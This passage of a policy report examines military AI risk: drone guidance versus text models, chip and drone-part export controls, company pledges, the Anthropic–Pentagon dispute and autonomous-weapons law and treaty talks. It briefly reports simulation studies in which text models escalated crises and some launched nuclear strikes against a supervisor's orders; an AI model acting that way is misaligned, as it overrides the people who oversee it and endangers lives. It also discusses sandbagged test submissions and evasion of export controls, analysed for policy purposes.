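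The facial-recognition company Clearview AI is a better example of commercial data reaching a battlefield. It says it has collected 2 billion pictures of faces from Russian social media, and it has offered its service to Ukraine. Wood and colleagues note that the legality of such collection is uncertain and the system's reliability unclear. Controls on personal data would matter here, but Clearview's system is not a text model either, so the example supports the argument about neglected uses more than the focus on commercial text models.

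Khlaaf and colleagues do not measure whether attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. A government could regulate both, and its officials might even take weapons software more seriously after learning about text models.

### Reasons to keep the focus on text models

Defenders of the present priorities can argue that the worst case matters more than the number of cases so far. As a hypothetical example, if text models raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 0.1% to 0.2%, expected deaths would rise by 1,000 a year, even though in almost every year nobody would die. Guidance software that caused 1,000 extra deaths a year in current wars would do the same expected harm, but people could see those deaths happening.

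The comparison therefore depends on a change of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of an event that has never happened. No experiment can measure such a change directly. The trial of novices makes large claims about text models less convincing, but it could not rule out an effect large enough to matter here. On these grounds, someone can reasonably worry more about text models without thinking drones are harmless.

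Large models are also entering military work, so the two categories overlap more each year. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies, and reviews experiments in which text models acted as national leaders in simulated crises. In one, all five models tested tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders and that better reasoning did not prevent this. Role-play is weak evidence about how officers would use a model's advice. But these dangers come from general-purpose models, so a rule for large models would at least cover the systems that create them.

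Most guidance software today does one narrow job, but robots may also come to use more general models. A weapon that could take a general goal, plan a route and deal with surprises would probably need a broader model. For this reason, Simmons-Edler and colleagues advise AI researchers to resist the use of large pretrained models in autonomous weapons. They expect specialised models to be less useful for weapons that operate far from human soldiers.

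Computation still limits what developers can train. Gupta and Reddie argue that it is an unstable substitute for testing, not that it is irrelevant. Building a leading text model from scratch takes a great many advanced chips, and a country without them will usually be slower. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues from a mathematical model that diminishing returns will shrink the advantage of the largest systems, but that would happen gradually.

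Fujimoto and Benz suggest that computation may be a better indicator of risk in military AI than in AI generally. They propose research to test this and, if it proves true, limiting computation for military systems alone. The evidence from drone guidance suggests otherwise, because the models that matter are tiny. The idea is more plausible for planning and command software that uses large models. Learned piloting falls in between, since developers may run enormous numbers of simulated flights to train a very small policy.

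### Machine guidance and armed groups

There is little public evidence that armed groups use machine-learned guidance, though they have used drones for about a decade. Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters in Iraq and Syria, and Yemen's Houthi movement has launched long-range drones at cities and ships. In the well-documented attacks, people mostly steered the drones by radio or set a route before launch.

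The closest case is from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, during fighting in 2020. The panel described the drone as able to attack without a data link to its operator. It did not document a strike in which the drone selected its own target, and the manufacturer has said that an operator must order each attack. The forces were also fighting for an internationally recognised government with Turkish support. The case is therefore better evidence that states pass advanced drones to their allies than that armed groups can build them.

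Simmons-Edler and colleagues nonetheless expect autonomous weapons to spread widely. They count at least 24 models of loitering munition made in 16 countries. These drones circle until they find a target and then crash into it, though the models differ greatly in how much they do by themselves. They think the necessary engineers are easy to find, but accept that fitting the software to a particular weapon takes real work. An armed group would also struggle to collect good training images and to test its weapons without attracting attention. Support from a state could remove most of these obstacles.

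How much a group would gain depends mostly on how heavily its opponent jams radio signals and on how many trained pilots the group has.

Poor precision would deter groups that are willing to kill civilians less than it deters most armies, because a force that tries to obey the laws of war cannot use a detector that often mistakes civilian cars for military ones. Tests of whether a system is accurate enough for an army may therefore underestimate its value to such groups.

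## Controls on chips, drone parts, data and models

A group that wants machine-guided drones needs small computers, motors, airframes, a model, and pictures to train it on. Governments require licences to export some of these, and a few AI companies limit what armed forces may do with their models. The most elaborate controls cover data-centre chips, which drones don't carry.

### Data-centre chips

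In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the fastest AI chips to China, to slow China's military modernisation. Chinese companies could no longer buy those chips but could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips as data centres there sold computing time to China. A rule of October 2023 covered chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether this included renting.

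In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the diffusion framework. Trusted allies would get chips easily, China and other adversaries would be refused, and most other countries would have a quota. The framework also controlled exports of some advanced models' parameters. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it was then still unclear which parts applied.

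President Trump loosened the controls further in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule set the conditions, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold to American customers, an independent tester in the United States must check the chips, and they face a 25% tariff as they pass through the country.

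By May 2026 the department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to a congressional report described in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

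Few of these chips reached China at first. In July 2026 the official in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was itself restricting imports to encourage the use of domestic processors, and Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's family to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

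On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on renting advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to a data centre anywhere that gives companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and repeals most of the diffusion framework. The department claims that its 2023 wording already banned such renting, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

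After the rule appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Many members of Congress disagree. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, one bill would give Congress a larger role in changes to export rules and another would make chipmakers track where their advanced processors are. The third would press allies to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment.

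The case for tracking chips is that some are smuggled past export controls. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some of the company's chips had been diverted there, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He also argues that shutting Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese rival Huawei a protected home market. The dispute over chip exports is mostly about who will build the largest models.

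### Why the chip rules miss drones

Under the American rules, a chip's score is the trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. Small computers and phones usually advertise their speed in 8-bit operations, and the table uses the same formula for them.

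| Processor or limit | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 16,000 |
| Data-centre chips that need a licence for China | from 4,800 |
| Lowest score the rule can cover, for chips that pack their computing power densely | 1,600 |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin, used in drones | 1,100 |
| Nvidia RTX 4060, a mid-range gaming card | 970 |
| Chip listed for the V-Bat drone | 800 |
| AI processor in a 2023 iPhone | 280 |

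The Jetson's score comes from Gupta and Reddie's comparison of it with an H200. A limit low enough to cover the Jetson would come close to covering ordinary gaming computers, and a limit of 800 would cover the gaming card.

Training drone software doesn't bring it under the rules either. The vehicle detector in the previous section needed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a single H200 could in theory perform in 50 minutes. Even if training took a hundred times longer in practice, a Chinese company could finish it in half a week on one rented chip, and the new rule starts at about 750 chips. The chip controls matter more for large text models and large-scale flight simulation.

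### Smuggled computers and substitute parts

A different type of control, based on the buyer's country, does apply to the drone's computer. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies have banned exports to Russia of most electronics useful in weapons. The ban includes chips far slower than an H200 and parts that buyers elsewhere can order online.

Russia still gets many of the banned parts. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems for *Silicon Lifeline* (2022) and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies. Russia could have bought some of these before the ban. The Jetson computers in later drones are better evidence of evasion, because the drones were new. Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding one, on a Chinese-made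 circuit board, in the V2U drone.

The ban makes parts more expensive. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other buyers. If the $150 guidance module from the earlier example rose in price by 87%, it would cost about $280. At the claimed 75% hit rate, a hit would then cost about $1,040 instead of $870, still less than a third of the $3,330 for a typical pilot without the software. Nearly doubling the price of a cheap part therefore does little to discourage its use, though delays and unreliable supplies can also hurt a manufacturer.

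China has more influence over drone production because it makes most of the world's small drones and many of their motors, batteries and cameras. In September 2023 it began requiring licences to export certain drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radio equipment. It also banned the export of any civilian drone that the seller knows is for military use. A year later it added some precise motion sensors to the list and dropped temporary controls on certain consumer drones.

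China can withhold these supplies from some buyers and not others. In October 2024 it sanctioned the American company Skydio over sales to Taiwan. Skydio relied on Chinese batteries and had to ration them to one per drone. In May 2025 President Zelensky of Ukraine said that China had stopped selling Mavic drones to Ukraine and other European countries but was still supplying Russia. China denied favouring either side.

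Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese engines were reaching a Russian maker of long-range attack drones through front companies, which labelled the engines as refrigeration units in shipping papers. A licence system works only if customs officers can spot false labels or the exporting state wants to investigate. China says it strictly controls such exports.

Manufacturers have also found substitutes. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 FPV drones that it said used only Ukrainian-made components. Parts assembled in Ukraine can still contain foreign chips, and most drone motors use magnets that come almost entirely from China. Controlling magnets would therefore affect more of the drone industry than controlling finished motors, but it would also affect makers of electric cars, fans and power tools.

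### Agreements between exporting states

Two international arrangements coordinate national controls, and neither was designed for small drones. The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Its 35 members agree on what to restrict, and each issues its own licences. Members should almost always refuse to export a missile or drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. They review other systems with a range of 300 km or more case by case.

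An American Reaper drone exceeds the stricter limit, but in 2020 the United States decided to apply the case-by-case rule to large drones that fly slower than 800 km/h, which made aircraft such as the Reaper easier to export. Russia's Shahed-type drones, with warheads of around 50 kg and ranges of well over 1,000 km, also fall under the case-by-case rule. The regime doesn't cover the Hornet and FPV drones because their ranges are below 300 km. Better guidance makes light warheads more useful, so payload is becoming a worse measure of danger.

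The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Its 42 members share a control list, but each decides which licences to grant. The list includes any drone specially designed for military use, whatever its size. It covers civilian drones only if they can fly out of the operator's sight and stay up for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can also handle strong gusts. A racing drone that flies for ten minutes is exempt, along with most of its parts, even though a soldier can attach a grenade to it after the sale.

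Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which changes its control list by consensus. Since 2022, the United States and several allies have therefore adopted some new controls nationally instead of waiting for Russian agreement. China is not a member of Wassenaar or the Missile Technology Control Regime, though it says it follows the missile regime's guidelines.

### Software, models and data

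Military software is in principle easier to control than a motor, because it has a narrower purpose. Wassenaar's munitions list includes software specially designed for listed weapons, and the US Munitions List includes flight-control systems that let armed drones coordinate their targeting. A company therefore usually needs a licence to export a tank-recognition module for an attack drone.

American export regulations generally exempt software and research that anyone can obtain freely, and the Wassenaar dual-use list has a similar exemption. A researcher can therefore post a general vision model that finds cars and people in aerial pictures, and a weapon maker can then retrain it. The retrained model would be a military product, but the retraining happens on the weapon maker's own computers, where customs officers can't inspect it.

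Restricting the original model would also restrict the software that counts traffic, finds lost hikers and checks crops. The model's parameters contain nothing specific to weapons that officials could remove.

In January 2020 the Commerce Department introduced a narrower rule, requiring a licence to export certain software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial imagery to any country except Canada. The rule applied to software that let a user mark example objects on screen, adjust those examples for size, colour and rotation, train a network on them, and use the network to find more. A program that lacked even one of these four functions was exempt, as was one that its developers had published. These specific criteria excluded ordinary software, but they also made the rule easy to design around.

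The diffusion framework contained the only American export control on trained models in general. It applied to unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have covered a drone detector. The November 2026 rule repealed the control before the department had enforced it.

Training data may be a more promising target for controls, since military images are scarce and become less useful as camouflage changes. The strongest control so far comes from the owners of the images. Ukraine's protected platform, for example, lets companies train on its combat footage without receiving the files. This kind of control no longer works once someone has published a dataset, as happened with the Zhousidun warship images.

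Since April 2025 an American rule has restricted the sale of large collections of Americans' location, health and biometric records to China, Russia and several other countries. The rule could make it harder for those governments to identify and follow individuals, but it does not cover pictures of lorries and tanks.

### Setting thresholds by testing

Gupta and Reddie want regulators to start from what a system can do. They would first list dangerous tasks, such as recognising targets in cluttered scenes or coordinating drones under jamming. For each task, testers would specify the data, the measure of success, the conditions and the hardware. A drone test might measure precision and recall as image quality falls, or count completed missions after the simulated loss of several aircraft.

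The tests would run continuously. A chipmaker applying for an export licence would lend hardware to the testers, and the owner of a large private dataset would provide a representative sample. Academics and other approved outsiders would then build the best systems they could with these resources. If they achieved a dangerous result on ordinary hardware, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds.

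Repeated tests would show regulators how quickly the computation needed is falling, which a fixed limit cannot do. For drones, however, target recognition already works on an Nvidia Jetson, so a chip limit based on test results would fall to the level of gaming cards. Tests would be more useful for deciding which trained models and datasets need a licence. For example, a regulator could require one for any model that finds at least 70% of armoured vehicles at a fixed precision, without restricting the hardware.

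Whether a detector exceeded any such limit would depend heavily on the test pictures. With a limit of 0.7 for average precision, the detector trained on the Zhousidun images would need a licence if testers used pictures like its training set, but not if they used simulated views of a destroyer. Gupta and Reddie suggest xView, a public collection of labelled satellite images, as one possible source of test data. A car in those images is only about 15 pixels long and is seen from directly above, so the scores would be a poor guide to how well a detector works on a drone that approaches from the side.

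Exporters could also game the test. Unlike developers in ordinary AI competitions, who want high scores, an exporter that wants to avoid a licence has reason to submit a model that performs badly. The exporter could leave tanks out of the training pictures and let the customer add them later. To catch this, testers would have to retrain every model themselves, and the result would depend on how many pictures and how much time they used. Publishing the test pictures would let others check the results, but it would also provide training data for targeting software.

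Gupta and Reddie would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that works on AI measurement, run the tests on a secure version of the National AI Research Resource, a public computing programme. They want independent researchers and civil society to have a say, so that the companies being tested don't write the rules. They accept that developers could optimise against the benchmarks and that central testing could favour companies with privileged access. Armed forces, which buy the systems being tested, also own the best drone footage and may not want to share it with civil society. Chinese and Russian developers have no reason to submit their models, so the tests could inform American rules but wouldn't cover those models.

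### What companies have promised

Some companies have set their own limits on military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested the company's part in Project Maven. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms.

Google removed that list on 4 February 2025. Its executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote in the announcement that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law, but it no longer rules out any category of weapon.

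OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company dropped those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. That December it announced a partnership with Anduril to improve defences against drones, and in 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. When it agreed in early 2026 to put its models on classified networks, it said the models would not direct autonomous weapons. The contract language it published applied this limit only where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control, so a change of policy could narrow it.

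These pledges cover general-purpose models. The Ukrainian companies that make terminal guidance exist to build weapons and would have no reason to sign one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had gone further than most of its rivals in working with the armed forces. It had put Claude on classified networks through Palantir, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop national security uses. The Pentagon later demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

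Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each in his February 2026 statement. He considered mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons. He added that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

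The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. The two sides were therefore close on what the armed forces should do at present, but they disagreed about who should control the limits. Anthropic wanted them in the contract, which the Pentagon could not change alone, whereas the department could change its own policy.

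Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and signed the formal decision on 3 March. Such a designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its own systems and its contractors' work. Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
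|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who can pose the risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |
| Effect | An injunction blocks this designation | The Pentagon can exclude Claude |

The California judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. The appeals court disagreed about the motive, concluding under the law before it that the order followed from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). According to the same report, the court accepted that the Pentagon had skipped legally required procedures but held that the error was harmless.

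The Pentagon's main practical argument was that people could die if a model refused a task during an operation. The evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would breach its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate Claude after delivery. The evidence supports a worry about reliability, but it is much weaker support for treating the company as a security threat, since the Pentagon could have bought another model.

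Critics of the ruling worry about its effect on other companies. Seventeen former national security officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, told the court that no developer can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to such a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon, pointing to Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

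In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) make a more general case against suppliers' limits. They argue that a company can influence operations, even without hostile intent, by building refusals into a model, changing it in an update or withdrawing it. They recommend that armed forces keep the rules, logs and final approvals in their own software and make every supplier's model replaceable. This is sensible protection against a supplier that fails or raises its prices, but it would also remove most of the bargaining power that a company's ethical limits depend on.

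On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But the court refuses most such requests, so three cases are weak evidence that it will grant this one.

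The Pentagon told MeriTalk that it has stopped using Anthropic's products, eight months after the designation. Anthropic's refusal made things harder for the Pentagon, which needed months to replace a model it had built into its work. But American forces used Claude in the war with Iran during that time, and neither of the company's two limits prohibited ranking targets for a person to approve.

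## Laws, national rules and treaty talks on autonomous weapons

The law of war binds every army, whoever supplied its software, whereas a company's limits on its model bind only the customers who accept them. Governments broadly agree that the law covers autonomous weapons, but they have disagreed since 2014 about whether it is enough.

### What the law of war requires of software that makes errors

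The main rules on attacks in the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, and requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if they should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. The rule of precaution requires them to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but they accept the basic principles.

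None of these rules sets a maximum error rate, and a mistaken strike is not automatically unlawful. Lawyers ask what the planners knew or could have found out, and for targeting software the answer depends on where the planners use the software. The vehicle detector in the earlier example is right in 98% of its alerts where half the traffic is military, but in only 32% on a highway where one vehicle in a hundred is military.

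A drone that attacked on every alert might comply with the rule of distinction in the first location. In the second, two out of three strikes would hit civilian vehicles, and a commander who knew that and launched the drone anyway would be breaking the law. A commander who had seen only an average test score, and never asked how well the detector worked on highways, would have failed to take precautions.

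The risk to civilians also depends on how long the weapon searches. Suppose a drone watches a road where one civilian vehicle passes every minute and no military vehicle appears, and its software judges each vehicle independently. The table shows the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle.

| False-alarm rate | After 10 minutes | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 70% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 11% |

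A commander who can't change the software can still shorten the search, raise the confidence cut-off for an attack or choose a road that civilians have left. The duty of precaution requires these measures whenever feasible. The duty to call off an attack is harder to meet because a drone that has lost its link can't receive an order to stop.

Proportionality is also hard to judge, because software that recognises a tank does not count the people in the houses beside it. The commander has to estimate the likely harm before launch, for every place where the drone might find a tank, and that estimate becomes closer to a guess as the search area grows from one field to a whole district.

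### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Researchers know of only a minority of states that carry out such reviews regularly, and those states rarely publish the results.

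Reviewers can examine an artillery shell once, because the shell stays the same. A detector that passed its review on summer fields may fail in snow, and its developers may replace it within weeks to keep up with new camouflage. A full legal review of every version would delay the retraining that keeps the weapon accurate. A more practical review would approve the type of weapon for stated conditions and set a test that every new version has to pass. The test would need to measure false alarms as well as hits. The published pass mark in Ukraine's September trial of guidance modules did not include false alarms.

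Governments have not agreed on when and how to review modified weapon systems. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the French delegate listed such reviews among the subjects that still needed work, and the American delegate said experts had run out of time to settle the question, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

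### The Pentagon's directive

The most detailed public national rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. An officer who understands a drone's limits and sends it to search a defined area for an hour might meet that standard.

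To account for changing conditions, the directive requires developers to test a weapon realistically, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request new instructions. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so it could not have requested new instructions.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. It exempts some defensive weapons that a person supervises, such as a turret protecting a base from a mass attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

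The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI published contract language that cites it. Tan defended the directive's definitions that year against proposals to rewrite them. Congress requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days but does not have to approve it. A future secretary could loosen the rules without breaking any promise to another country.

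### Promises between governments

The United States has also sought voluntary commitments from other states. Its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, contains ten measures, including legal reviews, testing throughout a system's life, training against automation bias and the ability to switch a system off. Fifty-eight states, not including Russia or China, had endorsed it by late 2024.

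The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, which has run alongside the declaration. Each summit has ended with a non-binding document.

| Summit | Who endorsed the document | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia (not invited), Israel |
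| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | United States, China |

The document in Spain contained 20 principles, including human responsibility for the use of force. Support fell even though nothing in it was enforceable, so the major powers are reluctant to accept non-binding commitments as well as treaties.

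In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the only promise the United States and China have made together on military AI. They did not define control, and the statement does not rule out software that sorts the warning signals a leader would use to decide.

The next year, the UN General Assembly demanded human control over command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China did not vote against the resolution, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France did. Three of those four had publicly committed themselves to human control over nuclear use in 2022. They may have objected to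 the resolution's wider scope, since it covers whole communication systems and not just the decision to fire.

### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest

States have held treaty talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and incendiary weapons, and a 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

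Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, took over in 2017. In 2019 the states adopted 11 guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to these weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the options before the group in 2021 still ranged from a treaty to no new legal measures. At a conference that December, the states failed to agree on negotiations. In 2023 the group received a three-year mandate to write "a set of elements of an instrument", whose legal status was left open.

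Most supporters of a treaty want a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, has proposed the best-known version. Its proposal would ban two groups of weapons. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose effects users cannot adequately foresee and limit. This group would include a drone whose software nobody has tested in the terrain where it will fly, even if it performed well in tests elsewhere.

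The second ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC writes that it can hardly imagine realistic fighting in which using such weapons would not seriously risk breaking the law. They might attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, whom the law also protects. A detector that outputs "person" does not show whether someone is a civilian, wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also warns that if states develop such weapons, police forces might use them and armed groups might acquire them.

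Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under certain conditions, the most important being that they attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying passengers again by the time a drone finds it. On supply roads like those in occupied Ukraine, software could then choose an armoured vehicle by itself, but a person would have to select a requisitioned delivery lorry. This condition would put a force that depends on destroying such lorries at a considerable disadvantage, but it would most benefit civilians on the same road.

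### What the experts agreed

The group adopted its non-binding text by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirms that the law of war applies, and requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance. It also includes measures on reducing risks and on accountability.

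In August, the ICRC urged states to keep draft wording that required the functions for choosing and attacking targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The text also dropped references to design, development and ethics, and narrowed its scope from all international law to the law of war. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

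The loss of the word "reliability" matters because states could in principle have turned that requirement into a test with a pass mark. The remaining requirement, in the chair's summary, is that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances. That still rules out sending an untested detector into the snow. But under this requirement alone, an officer who understands that a weapon is wrong two times in three could go on using it.

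Some cuts came from a problem with wording. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair told delegates that "shall" was unacceptable to some because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He therefore removed the paragraph. The Austrian delegate regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other issues.

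Governments disagree about what even the surviving text means. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that the word "must" in the text reflects only the duties each state already has. She added that its references to control and human judgment create no new standard and do not mean constant direct control of a weapon. In September the Russian delegate said that each state should decide what form human control takes. If states read the text this way, it would not require any of them to change their existing weapons.

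### Which weapons a definition covers

The agreed description is probably the most useful part of the text, because it determines which weapons any later rule will cover. A draft from December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described autonomous weapons as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The chair recorded that the final version depends on what a weapon can do, and that the group had rejected proposals based on its purpose or main function.

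On this reading, a drone that normally waits for an operator's approval still counts as an autonomous weapon if its software can choose and attack a target without it. Otherwise a manufacturer could escape the rules by shipping the drone with that function switched off.

The chair also distinguished a particular group of targets, such as a formation that the attackers have identified, from a class of targets, such as "tanks". The description covers a weapon that selects its own targets from all the tanks in an area, but it can exclude a weapon sent against the identified formation.

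States argued at length over the words "lethal" and "identify" in the definition of autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among the states that insisted on "lethal", while Brazil, Ireland, Switzerland and others pointed out that the law doesn't classify weapons by lethality. If a weapon has to identify a target as well as select and attack it, a simple device that reacts to pressure or heat may not count. The ICRC's definition covers any weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention, and it considers mines a basic example.

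Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues want to regulate a narrower class, lethal autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. They argue that modern AI adds its own dangers, including poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings, and that existing frameworks don't separate these from the dangers of older automatic weapons.

| Weapon | Pentagon directive | Experts' text | ICRC | Simmons-Edler and colleagues |
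|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | No | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Missile that attacks any enemy radar in an area, using stored signals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drone that follows a vehicle its pilot marked | No | No | No | No |
| Drone that searches a district with a vision model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turret that shoots down drones by itself | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "lethal" | Yes | Depends on its software and on "lethal" |
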